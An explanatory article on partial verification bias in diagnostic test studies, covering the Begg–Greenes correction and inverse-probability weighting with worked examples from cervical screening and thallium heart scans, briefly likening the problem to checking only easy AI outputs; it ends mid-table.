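# Partial verification bias in diagnostic medicine and what it implies for verifying only easy AI outputs

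## Why some patients never get the definitive test

Partial verification bias, also called work-up bias or referral bias, is an error in the measured accuracy of a diagnostic test. It arises when researchers confirm the true diagnosis in only some of the patients they tested, and those patients differ from the rest. This usually happens because the test under study is cheap and harmless, while the procedure that settles the diagnosis is expensive, unpleasant or risky, so doctors reserve that procedure for patients who seem likely to be ill.

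For example, *The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal is directly proportional* (Bigras and de Marval, 2005), a Swiss study of cervical screening, compared two tests on 13,842 women. The tests were a smear, in which a technician looks for abnormal cells under a microscope, and a test for the DNA of human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus behind most cervical cancers. Both used material from a single scrape of the cervix. To find out who had a precancerous lesion, a gynaecologist had to inspect the cervix through a magnifying instrument (colposcopy) and take a biopsy. The researchers requested this for all 1,334 women with at least one positive test and obtained a usable biopsy from 1,031 of them, or 77 percent. Among the 12,508 women with two negative tests, they obtained one from 502, or 4 percent.

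The same question arises for AI outputs. An automated judge or monitor can label every answer at little cost, but full expert review is slow and expensive. If people review only the answers that are easy to check, the judge's accuracy on those answers may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest.

### The basic measures of accuracy

The *index test* is the test whose accuracy researchers are measuring. The Swiss study had two, the smear and the HPV test. The *reference standard*, or gold standard, is the definitive test, here colposcopy with biopsy. Researchers treat its result as the truth, although a biopsy can also miss a lesion. A *verified* patient has received the reference standard.

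Suppose that 200 patients all receive both the index test and the reference standard, with these results:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index test positive | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Index test negative | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients who test positive on the index test (40 out of 50, or 80 percent). Specificity is the share of healthy patients who test negative on it (90 out of 150, or 60 percent). The positive predictive value is the share of patients with positive results who have the disease (40 out of 100, or 40 percent), and the negative predictive value is the share of patients with negative results who are healthy (90 out of 100, or 90 percent).

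Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table, and predictive values along the rows. Doctors tend to choose whom to verify by row, according to the index test result. If they give the reference standard to all 100 patients with a positive index test and to nobody else, they still learn that 40 of the 100 are diseased, so they get the right positive predictive value. But they can't calculate the sensitivity, because its denominator of 50 includes ten diseased patients whom the index test missed and who were never verified.

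De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that, as a general rule, if verification depends only on the index test result, sensitivity and specificity are biased but the predictive values are not. If doctors also use other information about the patient to decide whom to verify, the predictive values can be biased too. When patients with positive results are more likely to be verified, sensitivity typically looks too high and specificity too low.

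### How reference results go missing

Doctors and researchers leave patients unverified for different reasons, and the reason largely determines whether researchers can correct the estimates afterwards. *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies* (Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four patterns: incidental, by study design, due to clinical practice, and due to infeasibility. The paper addresses prospective studies, in which researchers recruit patients in advance and would ideally give every patient both tests.

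*Incidental* gaps happen by accident, as when a few blood samples in a study of rapid malaria tests went missing before anyone could examine them under the microscope. A patient's health doesn't affect whether a sample gets lost, so the remaining patients are a random subset of the original group. Leaving out the others makes the estimates less precise but, in a large enough study, does no other harm.

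Other gaps are part of the study design. Where a disease is rare, verifying thousands of negative results is expensive and finds few missed cases, so researchers may verify a random sample of them. Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues (2026), in *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, did so in schools in northern Uganda, where rheumatic heart disease, a form of valve damage that begins with a streptococcal infection, is common. Nurses with handheld ultrasound devices screened 11,180 eligible children. All 522 who screened positive had a full heart scan the same day, and members of an expert panel read the scans without knowing the nurses' findings. Of the 10,658 who screened negative, 3,301 had the full scan. The researchers selected these children at random within age bands, setting the fraction drawn from each band so that their ages roughly matched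 those of the children who had screened positive. The other 7,357 children have no reference result, but the researchers set the odds of selection, and no doctor's judgement affected who was chosen.

A random sample of this kind can still be too small. Naaktgeboren and colleagues note that it has to include enough people who have the disease, and that no formula exists for setting its size in advance. None of the 502 Swiss women with two negative tests had a high-grade lesion, but at 95 percent confidence that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent. Among 12,508 women, that rate would mean about 75 lesions, nearly as many as the 82 that all the biopsies in the study found. Bigras and de Marval nevertheless put the negative predictive value of the two tests together at 100 percent, with a confidence interval of 99.98 to 100, which is as narrow as if all 12,508 women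 had had a biopsy. Their other interval, 99.84 to 100, is easier to defend because it rests on 1,926 actual biopsies from three studies, none of which found a high-grade lesion. It would still allow for about 20 missed cases among the 12,508 women, provided that the women in the other two studies resemble the Swiss ones.

The most common problem arises from ordinary care, a pattern that Naaktgeboren and colleagues call data missing *due to clinical practice*. Researchers may intend to verify every patient, but symptoms and earlier test results influence which patients receive the reference standard. Their example is a study of faecal calprotectin, a protein in the stool that rises when the gut is inflamed. The reference standard was endoscopy with biopsy, but only patients with at least one warning sign received it.

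Doctors have good reason to hold back from endoscopy in children with abdominal pain. Holtman, Lisman-van Leeuwen and colleagues (2013), in *Challenges in diagnostic accuracy studies in primary care*, cite Dutch figures of 2,500 new cases of non-specific abdominal pain per 100,000 children a year, compared with 5.2 of inflammatory bowel disease. Endoscopy, the definitive test for the disease, requires full anaesthesia or deep sedation. Holtman and colleagues reasonably argue that it would be unethical to put hundreds of children through it for each one who is ill.

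*Diagnostic efficacy of fecal markers combined with alarm symptoms* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fuzhou, China, had the same difficulty. It reviewed the records of 571 children with chronic abdominal pain, all of whom had stool tests. Doctors had classed 347 of them as having functional pain, meaning pain without an underlying gut disease. According to the paper, children in this group had an endoscopy if they had an alarm symptom, such as weight loss, or if their calprotectin reached 60 micrograms per gram of stool. Only 69 of the 347 had an endoscopy. In a commentary, Kakiuchi (2026) objected that the alarm symptoms and calprotectin level were part of the diagnostic strategy under evaluation and also helped decide who was verified. A child with no alarm symptoms and calprotectin below the threshold could have had a disease that nobody checked for. Kakiuchi asked for a pathway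 fixed in advance and long follow-up of children who test negative, rather than endoscopy for every child.

The published figures also cast doubt on the rule itself. The accuracy figures that Liu and colleagues report imply that at least 95 of the 347 children had an alarm symptom or a raised calprotectin level. Under the rule, all of them should have had an endoscopy, but fewer did. Either doctors made exceptions or some of the figures are wrong. In both cases, a statistician who relied on the stated rule would be mistaken about who was verified and why.

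Finally, verification may be *infeasible*. Doctors can biopsy a suspicious spot on a breast ultrasound, but women with clear scans go without a biopsy because there is no lesion to put the needle into. De Groot and colleagues summarise the problem as "where to biopsy?" and describe it in patients with oesophageal cancer too. Doctors scan these patients for distant metastases before surgery, but can take tissue only from the hotspots on the scan. Some organs can be sampled even when no lesion is visible. When the Swiss gynaecologists saw no lesion on the cervix, they brushed the canal firmly and sent the material to the laboratory, which gave a result from a cruder sample than a directed biopsy.

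Naaktgeboren and colleagues also call the reference standard infeasible when doctors could perform it but have ruled it out for an entire subgroup. One example is angiography for blood clots in the lung, which is invasive and can cause serious complications. De Groot and colleagues report that doctors now consider it unethical in low-risk patients. Missing verification is classed as clinical practice instead if at least a few of the low-risk patients still get verified.

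Real studies combine these patterns. The Swiss researchers left most of the women with negative tests unverified by design. Another 248 women, who had tested positive, went without a biopsy because, as happens in clinical practice, they refused, missed appointments or had their follow-up through other laboratories. A further 55 had a biopsy that the laboratory could not use. These failures look accidental, unless the brush samples, taken from women without a visible lesion, failed more often than the directed biopsies. In that case, women without a visible lesion are over-represented among the 55.

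When a patient cannot have the preferred test, researchers often substitute a different, usually weaker one. This is called *differential verification*, as distinct from *partial verification*, in which some patients have no reference result at all. Holtman and colleagues, for example, planned a year of follow-up instead of endoscopy for children without warning signs. Results from the two tests are not interchangeable. In suspected appendicitis, for instance, examining the tissue reveals slight inflammation that would have healed by itself and that follow-up would never detect.

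### What the gaps depend on

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of being missing depends on. *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression* credits the three standard categories to the statistician Donald Rubin. The category names are unhelpful, and the middle one misleads almost everyone at first.

Reference results are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a missing result is unrelated to anything about the patient, including the test result, symptoms and disease. Incidental gaps, such as the lost malaria samples, fall into this category.

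Results of the definitive test are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on information that the researchers have on record. The gaps need not be random in the everyday sense. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, simulated studies in which 80 percent of patients with a positive result were verified but only 40 percent of those with a negative result. These data are missing at random because, among patients with the same test result, the diseased and the healthy have the same chance of verification. The verified patients with a negative result can therefore stand in for the unverified ones. Gaps by study design also fall into this category. In Uganda, the chance of a full scan depended on the nurse's finding and, for children who screened negative, on their age band, and the researchers recorded both.

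Results are *missing not at random* if, even among patients with identical records, the chance that a result is missing depends on whether the patient has the disease or on something unrecorded that is related to it. For example, a doctor may order a biopsy because a patient looks unwell, but not record the reason. Patients who look unwell are more likely to have the disease, so if two patients have identical records, the one who had the biopsy is still more likely to have it. The verified patients therefore do not represent the unverified ones.

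When clinical practice leaves gaps in the results, they are missing at random if the researchers recorded everything that influenced the decision to test, but not if something that mattered went unrecorded. It is often unclear which is the case. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of early prostate cancer detection in 1,000 men. Of the 145 who met the criterion for an ultrasound examination with biopsy, 54 never had it, for unknown reasons. They may have been unable to get an appointment, which would be close to harmless, or their doctors may have thought cancer unlikely without recording it, which could bias the results.

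Cases where the definitive test is infeasible fit the missing-data scheme awkwardly. If women with a clear ultrasound never get a biopsy, whether a biopsy result is missing depends only on the recorded ultrasound result, so the data are formally missing at random. But no woman with a clear scan was verified, so there are no biopsy results from similar women to use in estimating the missing ones.

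Researchers can partly check why data are missing by comparing verified and unverified patients, as Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend. If the groups differ in age, symptoms or index test results, the data are not missing completely at random. The comparison cannot distinguish missing at random from missing not at random, because that distinction depends on information nobody recorded; de Groot and colleagues say that the data at hand cannot test the assumption. Researchers could find no difference between the 54 men and the 91 who had the biopsy on any recorded measurement, and still not know why the 54 stayed away.

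## How selective verification distorts accuracy, and the Begg–Greenes correction

If a study's records contain everything that influenced verification, the bias in sensitivity and specificity follows a simple rule, and a few lines of arithmetic can remove it. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) traces the problem's two usual names to two early papers. Ransohoff and Feinstein drew attention to it in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1978, calling it work-up bias after the work-up, the series of examinations a doctor orders to reach a diagnosis. Begg and Greenes called it verification bias in the statistics journal Biometrics in 1983 and proposed the correction now named after them.

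### The size of the bias

Suppose that verification depends only on the index test result, so that among patients with the same result, the diseased and the healthy are equally likely to be verified. Doctors verify a fraction *a* of the patients who test positive and a fraction *b* of those who test negative.

The effect is easiest to see in odds. The odds of sensitivity are the number of diseased patients who test positive divided by the number of diseased patients who test negative, so a sensitivity of 80 percent means odds of 4. Verification keeps a fraction *a* of the first number and a fraction *b* of the second. The naive estimate, which uses verified patients only, therefore has these odds:

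naive odds of sensitivity = (*a* ÷ *b*) × true odds of sensitivity

For specificity the fractions trade places, because the correct results among healthy patients are the negative ones:

naive odds of specificity = (*b* ÷ *a*) × true odds of specificity

Alonzo gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 100 are diseased, and a test with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. If everyone with a positive result is verified but only a tenth of those with a negative result, *a* ÷ *b* is 10. This multiplies the odds of sensitivity by 10, from 4 to 40, and divides the odds of specificity by 10, from 9 to 0.9. The naive sensitivity is then 98 percent and the naive specificity 47 percent.

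The bias depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. Verifying half of the positives and a twentieth of the negatives would produce the same bias while verifying half as many patients, so a study can double its number of biopsies without reducing the bias. The prevalence of the disease doesn't enter the formulas.

The patients left out of the analysis are mostly those with negative results. As Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) explain in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, leaving out those who have the disease raises the estimated sensitivity, and leaving out those who don't lowers the estimated specificity. The "test" can be a symptom. In the 1980s, doctors did not routinely order a brain scan for a suspected stroke, but they often ordered one for patients with a headache because they thought it made bleeding more likely. A study limited to scanned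 patients would therefore have overestimated the sensitivity of headache as a sign of bleeding and underestimated its specificity.

Kohn and colleagues' most extreme example is a study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis. All 1,366 children in the study had their appendix removed, and the pain came out as 96 percent sensitive and 5 percent specific. Kohn and colleagues take this to show that a child almost has to have such pain to get the operation.

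That is surely part of the explanation, but it probably can't be all of it. If we multiply the odds of sensitivity by the odds of specificity, *a* and *b* cancel out. The product, which epidemiologists call the diagnostic odds ratio, is the same in verified patients as in all patients, provided that only the test result affects verification. In the appendicitis study it is about 1.3, and a worthless test has a ratio of 1. If surgeons had chosen children for surgery by this pain alone, the pain would be close to worthless as a sign among unoperated children too. More likely, they operated on children without the pain only when other signs pointed strongly to appendicitis.

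### Predictive values

Predictive values are not biased in the simple case because each one concerns patients with a single test result. Among patients who test positive, the same fraction *a* of the diseased and of the healthy are verified, so the proportion of diseased patients doesn't change. In Alonzo's example, 170 people test positive, of whom 80, or 47 percent, are diseased, and all 170 are verified. Of the 830 people who test negative, 810 are healthy, as are 81 of the 83 who are verified, which is 98 percent in both cases.

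This protection disappears when doctors also take account of something else that is related to the disease. Take the 100 patients with positive results from the table in the first section, 40 of whom were diseased. Suppose that half of the 100 have chest pain and that the disease is commoner among them:

| Patients with a positive index test | Number | Diseased | Verified | Diseased among the verified |
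|---|---|---|---|---|
| With chest pain | 50 | 30 | 40 | 24 |
| Without chest pain | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 50 | 26 |

Here doctors verify 80 percent of the patients with pain and 20 percent of the others. The naive positive predictive value is 26 out of 50, or 52 percent, but the true value is 40 percent. The proportions within each row are still correct, at 60 percent and 20 percent. The overall proportion is too high because patients with pain make up half of the group but four-fifths of the verified patients.

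Chest pain would add no bias if it affected only who was verified and was unrelated to the disease among patients with the same test result. Such features are probably rare, since doctors pay attention to symptoms because they expect them to be informative.

### Deriving the correction

The Begg–Greenes method calculates sensitivity and specificity from the predictive values, which selective verification leaves intact. It uses Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of disease given a test result into the probability of a test result given disease. Here T+ and T− denote a positive and a negative index test, D+ denotes disease, and P(D+ | T+) is the probability of disease among patients who test positive.

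In this notation sensitivity is P(T+ | D+). By the definition of conditional probability,

P(T+ | D+) = P(T+ and D+) ÷ P(D+)

The top of the fraction equals P(D+ | T+) × P(T+). Every diseased patient has either a positive or a negative result, so the bottom is a sum of two such products:

P(T+ | D+) = P(D+ | T+) P(T+) ÷ [P(D+ | T+) P(T+) + P(D+ | T−) P(T−)]

Researchers can estimate everything on the right. They know P(T+) and P(T−) from all the patients, because everyone had the index test. They estimate P(D+ | T+) and P(D+ | T−) from the verified patients. Specificity has the same form, with the healthy in place of the diseased:

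P(T− | D−) = P(D− | T−) P(T−) ÷ [P(D− | T−) P(T−) + P(D− | T+) P(T+)]

The Begg–Greenes correction uses verified patients to estimate the probability of disease among all patients with the same test result. This is valid only if verified and unverified patients with the same result are equally likely to have the disease, which is the missing-at-random condition. If a doctor's unrecorded suspicion affected who was verified, the corrected figures can be wrong too.

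De Groot and colleagues describe the same calculation without probabilities, as filling in the two-by-two table that the study would have produced if every patient had been verified. Researchers take the proportion of diseased patients among the verified positives, apply it to the unverified positives, and do the same for the negatives. They then calculate sensitivity and specificity from the completed table as usual. The correction doesn't change the predictive values, because it uses them to fill in the table.

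### The thallium heart scans

The standard worked example is a study of a heart scan, *The importance of work-up (verification) bias correction in assessing the accuracy* (Cecil, Kosinski and colleagues, 1996). The scan is single-photon-emission computed tomography (SPECT) with thallium, a radioactive tracer that shows how well blood reaches the heart muscle under stress. The reference standard was coronary angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, and the researchers counted a patient as diseased if an artery looked more than 50 percent narrowed.

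Cecil and colleagues began with reports of 4,354 scans from 1986 to 1992. After they excluded patients with a previous heart attack or angiogram, 2,688 remained, and 471 of these had angiography within 90 days of the scan. Such a low rate is not unusual. *Effects of adjustment for referral bias on the sensitivity and specificity* (2002) covers 14,273 patients who had stress SPECT scans over ten years, and only 13 percent had angiography within three months.

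Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a tutorial for researchers, give the full counts:

| SPECT result | Diseased | Healthy | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

The naive sensitivity is 195 out of 200, or 97.5 percent, and the naive specificity is 39 out of 271, or 14.4 percent. On these figures, the scan misses almost nobody with the disease but raises a false alarm in six out of seven healthy people.

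To correct them, start with the positive scans. Among the 427 verified patients, 195 had the disease, or 45.7 percent. Applied to all 1,423 patients with a positive scan, that makes about 650 diseased and 773 healthy. Among the 44 verified patients with a negative scan, 5 had the disease, or 11.4 percent. Applied to all 1,265, that makes about 144 diseased and 1,121 healthy. The completed table looks like this:

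| SPECT result | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 650 | 773 | 1,423 |
| Negative | 144 | 1,121 | 1,265 |
| Total | 794 | 1,894 | 2,688 |

The corrected sensitivity is 650 out of 794, or 81.9 percent, and the corrected specificity is 1,121 out of 1,894, or 59.2 percent. The estimated share of patients with coronary disease falls from 42 percent among those verified to 30 percent among everyone scanned. Weighting each verified patient by 3.3 for a positive scan or 28.75 for a negative one gives the same results.

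The odds formula gives the same results. Doctors verified 30.0 percent of the patients with positive scans and 3.48 percent of those with negative scans, so *a* ÷ *b* is 8.63. The naive odds of sensitivity are 195 ÷ 5, or 39. Dividing by 8.63 gives corrected odds of 4.52, which correspond to a sensitivity of 81.9 percent. The naive odds of specificity are 39 ÷ 232, or 0.168. Multiplying by 8.63 gives corrected odds of 1.45, which correspond to a specificity of 59.2 percent.

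For a doctor, the lower sensitivity is probably the more important change. A test that detects 97.5 percent of cases looks good enough to rule out the disease, but after correction nearly one in five diseased patients has a normal scan. The uncorrected data already gave a negative predictive value of 88.6 percent, meaning that a patient with a normal scan still had about an 11 percent chance of disease.

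The corrected sensitivity is also much less certain. Arifin and Yusof give a 95 percent confidence interval of 95.3 to 99.7 percent for the naive figure and 68.1 to 93.1 percent for the corrected one. In the standard-error formula they print, about 98 percent of the variance comes from the 44 verified patients with negative scans, who stand in for 1,265. The correction is unstable even when its assumption holds, because it depends on the few missed cases found among those 44. If three of them had been diseased instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 88 percent, and with seven it would have been 76 percent.

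The interval for specificity, 55.4 to 62.4 percent, is much narrower because the study verified many healthy patients. Neither naive interval contains the corrected value for its measure, because an ordinary confidence interval accounts for chance variation in a random sample but not for how the sample was selected.

### The same correction on other tests

Harel and Zhou (2005), in *Multiple Imputation for Correcting Verification Bias*, reprint two older data sets, one on liver scans and the other on diaphanography, a way of looking for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Alonzo adds a study of stress echocardiography, an ultrasound examination of the heart under stress, in 487 emergency patients with chest pain. The Begg–Greenes formulas give these results, with the thallium scans for comparison:

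| Test | Positives verified | Negatives verified | Sensitivity, naive → corrected | Specificity, naive → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver scan | 61% | 37% | 89.5% → 83.6% | 62.8% → 73.8% |
| Thallium heart scan | 30% | 3.5% | 97.5% → 81.9% | 14.4% → 59.2% |
| Diaphanography | 55% | 6% | 78.8% → 29.2% | 80.0% → 97.3% |
| Stress echocardiography | 62.5% | 6.9% | 74.1% → 24.0% | 65.0% → 94.4% |

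The diaphanography row is recalculated here from the counts because Harel and Zhou report a corrected sensitivity of 28.0 percent and a specificity of 97.4 percent, which don't quite match the values calculated from their table.

In the last three rows, the ratio of *a* to *b* is almost the same, between 8.6 and 9.1, but sensitivity drops by 16 percentage points for the thallium scan and by about 50 for the other two. The size of the drop also depends on the sensitivity each test starts with. Dividing odds of 39 by nine leaves a sensitivity above 80 percent, while dividing odds of 3 or 4 by nine leaves one below 30 percent. A reader therefore can't tell from the ratio alone how many percentage points to take off a published figure.

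The liver data have also been used in teaching. In 1994, the statisticians Altman and Bland introduced sensitivity and specificity to BMJ readers with a table that, as reproduced in Switzerland Omics' *Sensitivity and specificity* (2021), has the same four counts as Harel and Zhou's 344 verified patients. Harel and Zhou list another 306 patients who had the scan but no verification. The textbook example is therefore a naive estimate of the scan's accuracy in everyone who had it.

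The echocardiography result is doubtful for a different reason. Of the 28 verified patients with a negative test, 15 had coronary disease. The correction applies that rate to all 407 patients with a negative test, which implies that 218 of them had significant disease. More likely, doctors sent patients with a negative test for angiography when something else worried them. In that case, the 28 were sicker than the rest, and the true sensitivity is higher than 24 percent. Working out the implied number of cases takes little work and can expose an assumption that the formula cannot test.

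### Adding age and other recorded features

If doctors used recorded patient features as well as the test result to decide whom to verify, the remedy is to apply the correction separately within each group of similar patients and add up the results. In the chest-pain example, 60 percent of the 50 patients with pain is 30 diseased patients, and 20 percent of the 50 without pain is 10. The total is 40 out of 100, which matches the true 40 percent.

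The heart data include each patient's age group, under 60 or older. When Arifin and Yusof add age to the correction, the corrected sensitivity rises from 81.9 to 84.0 percent and the specificity falls from 59.2 to 59.1 percent. The predictive values, which the simple correction does not change, also shift. The positive predictive value falls from 45.7 to 44.4 percent and the negative rises from 88.6 to 90.5 percent. These changes are small, and the confidence interval for the age-adjusted sensitivity runs from 69.7 to 93.6 percent, so we can't tell from these data whether adjusting for age improved the estimate.

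Every extra feature divides the patients into smaller groups. The heart data also record sex and whether the patient exercised or took the drug dipyridamole to stress the heart. Together with age, these make eight groups for each scan result. The 44 verified patients with negative scans would average fewer than six per group. Only five of them had disease, so at least three of the eight groups would contain no verified case of disease. The correction would then count no missed cases in those groups.

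Researchers therefore usually replace the separate groups with a statistical model. Arifin and Yusof use an extension by Alonzo and Pepe, who fit a logistic regression to the verified patients. Logistic regression is a standard model for estimating a probability from several features at once. The fitted model gives a probability of disease for every patient, verified or not. The corrected sensitivity is the sum of these probabilities over patients with a positive test, divided by their sum over all patients. This also works for features such as exact age, which have too many values to form groups.

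Using a model adds the assumption that it describes the relation between the features and the disease well enough. This assumption is unnecessary if the model gives each combination of test result and features its own disease rate. With that setting, the R package that Arifin (2025) documents in *PVBcorrect* reproduces the original 1983 method, and the small-group problem returns.

Other tests can take the place of age or symptoms. In a screening programme, an abnormal result on any one of several tests may lead to a biopsy. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, a paper on the prostate screening study IP1-PROSTAGRAM, describes the method for three tests. If each test is either positive or negative, there are eight combinations of results, and the verified people in each combination represent the unverified people with the same results. De Groot and colleagues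 caution that extending the method beyond a single test result requires exact knowledge of why patients were or weren't verified.

### Tests with more than two results

Many tests produce a number or a grade, and results above a chosen cutoff count as positive. Lowering the cutoff detects more diseased patients but also labels more healthy ones as positive. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, for every possible cutoff. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient has a higher result than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

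In 1984, Gray, Begg and Greenes extended the correction to ROC curves for tests with ordered grades, such as a radiologist's degree of suspicion that an image shows cancer. The basic calculation carries over grade by grade. Suppose that a radiologist grades 1,000 scans, and that doctors verify all the suspicious ones, half of the uncertain ones and a tenth of the clear ones:

| Grade | Patients | Verified | Diseased among the verified | Estimated diseased in all |
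|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Uncertain | 200 | 100 | 15 | 30 |
| Clear | 700 | 70 | 1 | 10 |

The last column is each grade's disease rate multiplied by the number of patients with that grade, and it adds up to 100 diseased patients out of 1,000. If only suspicious scans count as positive, the corrected sensitivity is 60 percent and the false-positive rate is 4 percent. If uncertain scans count too, the figures are 90 and 23 percent. The verified patients alone would give 79 and 21 percent at the first cutoff, and 99 and 64 percent at the second.

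Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.82 before correction and 0.88 after. The uncorrected sensitivities and false-positive rates are both too high, and these errors partly offset each other, so the uncorrected area is closer to the corrected one than the separate rates might suggest. Alonzo warns that the uncorrected area can also be too high, depending on how accurate the test is and how doctors select patients for verification.

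If doctors verified none of the clear scans, the estimated disease rate for that grade would be zero divided by zero, so they could not use the formula to estimate how many of the 700 were ill.

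## Weighting, imputation and doubly robust estimates

The Begg–Greenes correction fills in the diagnoses that a study never obtained. Statisticians can also leave those diagnoses blank and make each verified patient count for more, a method called inverse-probability weighting. When only the index test result affects verification, the two methods give exactly the same answer. They can disagree when researchers use a statistical model to include age, symptoms and other features. The choice then depends largely on whether the researchers better understand the disease or the decision to verify.

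### Weighting the verified patients

Weighting comes from survey sampling. Alonzo credits a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, who studied how to estimate a population total when some members are more likely than others to be sampled. They divided each sampled value by that member's chance of selection. If a pollster interviews one in ten city residents and one in two villagers, each city interview counts ten times and each village interview twice.

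This works because everyone in the population counts once on average. A person whose chance of selection is π counts as 1 ÷ π people if selected and as zero otherwise, so their average count is π × (1 ÷ π), which is 1. This holds however unequal the chances of selection are.

In a diagnostic study, the sample is the verified patients and π is the verification probability. Alonzo and Pepe (2005), in *Assessing accuracy of a continuous screening test*, used this idea to correct verification bias. Let T be 1 for a positive index test and 0 for a negative one, let D be 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one, and let V be 1 for a verified patient and 0 for an unverified one. With Σ meaning a sum over all patients, the weighted estimates are:

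sensitivity = Σ (V × T × D ÷ π) ÷ Σ (V × D ÷ π)

specificity = Σ (V × (1 − T) × (1 − D) ÷ π) ÷ Σ (V × (1 − D) ÷ π)

Unverified patients drop out of every sum because their V is 0, so their unknown D isn't needed. Alonzo and Pepe were mainly interested in tests that produce a number. For those tests, T is 1 whenever the result reaches a chosen cutoff, and repeating the calculation at every cutoff gives a corrected ROC curve.

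Sometimes researchers know π because they set it themselves. In the Ugandan school study, each child who screened negative and had the full heart scan stands for about 3.2 children on average, and the exact weight depends on the child's age band. In studies based on ordinary care, researchers have to estimate π, usually with a logistic regression that uses the test result and other recorded features to predict whether a patient was verified.

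For the thallium heart scans, the estimate is simply the share of patients verified for each scan result, which gives weights of 3.33 for a positive scan and 28.75 for a negative one:

sensitivity = (195 × 3.33) ÷ (195 × 3.33 + 5 × 28.75) = 81.9 percent

specificity = (39 × 28.75) ÷ (39 × 28.75 + 232 × 3.33) = 59.2 percent

### When weighting and Begg–Greenes agree

The Begg–Greenes figures were the same because the two calculations are equivalent. Suppose that *n* patients share a test result, and that doctors verify *v* of them and find *d* with the disease. Begg–Greenes multiplies the disease rate among the verified patients by the size of the group, (*d* ÷ *v*) × *n*. Weighting multiplies the number of diseased patients found by the inverse of the verification rate, *d* × (*n* ÷ *v*).

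The equality also holds when researchers divide patients by age, sex or any other feature, as long as they estimate a separate verification rate and disease rate for every combination of test result and features. Statisticians call such a model *saturated*. Arifin and Yusof compared the two methods in 24 simulated settings where only the test result mattered, and the results agreed to three decimal places every time.

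In the same paper, Begg–Greenes and weighting both give a sensitivity of 29.2 percent for diaphanography, the light-based breast test, but the 95 percent confidence interval is 13.4 to 44.9 percent for Begg–Greenes and 17.7 to 54.8 percent for weighting. Arifin and Yusof suggest that the difference may depend on whether a method estimates the probability of disease or of verification. That can't be the reason here, because the two methods would give equal estimates in any other sample as well, so their estimates vary by the same amount from sample to sample.

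The more likely cause is how they calculated the intervals. They used a formula that is symmetrical around the estimate for Begg–Greenes, and the bootstrap for weighting, which redraws patients at random from the data many times and recalculates the estimate each time. *Correction* (Harel and Zhou, 2008), a notice about their earlier work on the same data, gives a second Begg–Greenes interval for the same estimate, calculated on the log-odds scale, of 16.1 to 46.9 percent. Only seven verified women with a negative test had cancer, and with so few cases the method used to calculate the interval can matter more than the choice of correction.

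### When they disagree

With many features, the groups in a saturated model become too small. Researchers then have to simplify, and the two methods simplify different things.

In the chest-pain example from the previous section, 40 of 100 patients with a positive test were diseased. Doctors verified 80 percent of the 50 patients with chest pain and found 24 cases. They verified 20 percent of the 50 without chest pain and found 2. Weighting each case by the inverse of its group's verification rate gives 24 ÷ 0.8 + 2 ÷ 0.2 = 40 diseased patients, the correct total. If the statistician leaves chest pain out of the verification model, the model assigns every patient a rate of 50 percent and the estimate becomes 26 ÷ 0.5 = 52.

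Begg–Greenes is just as vulnerable, but to mistakes in the disease model. It gives the correct 40 with a separate disease rate for each group, but 52 with a single rate for everyone. If the statistician includes chest pain in only one of the two models, the method that uses that model gives 40 and the other gives 52.

The verification model is usually easier to get right. Researchers know whether each patient was verified, so in the heart study they could fit this model to all 2,688 patients. They could fit a disease model only to the 471 who had angiography, and just five of those had the disease and a negative scan. Researchers can also ask doctors how they chose which patients to verify.

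Weighting is often less precise, though. *Bias-corrected methods for estimating the receiver operating characteristic surface* (To Duc, Chiogna and Adimari, 2015) extends Alonzo and Pepe's methods from two disease categories to three. In one simulation with 250 patients and correct models, estimates of one accuracy measure had a standard deviation of 0.071 with weighting and 0.053 with a disease model. To Duc and colleagues call the difference slight, but a study that used weighting would need about 80 percent more patients to be as precise.

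A compromise is to use the verification model only to sort patients. Arifin and Yusof describe a method by He and McDermott, who estimate each patient's verification probability and divide the patients into a few groups with similar probabilities. They then use the patient's group as a single feature in place of the long list of original ones.

### The overlap condition

Weighting requires every kind of patient to have some chance of verification. Statisticians call this condition *overlap*, because verified and unverified patients must overlap in their recorded features. The mathematical results of To Duc and colleagues require a slightly stronger condition, that every patient's chance of verification is at least some fixed minimum above zero.

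If a whole group goes unverified, weighting can fail without warning. Suppose doctors verify only patients with a positive test. Every verified patient then has a positive result, so the weighted sensitivity is 100 percent and the weighted specificity is 0 percent, whatever the true values. The formulas never divide by zero, because patients with no chance of verification are not in the sums. The Begg–Greenes method does divide by zero here, which makes the failure visible.

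A regression model for the disease can also hide the gap. If doctors sent only children with a calprotectin level above 60 for endoscopy, a logistic regression could still produce a probability of bowel disease for a child with a level of 20. That probability would come from the assumed shape of the curve, without data from any child with a similar level.

Very small probabilities satisfy the condition but make the estimate unstable. A patient counts as 1 ÷ π with probability π and as zero otherwise, so the variance of this count is (1 − π) ÷ π:

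| Verification probability | Weight of a verified patient | Variance of the count |
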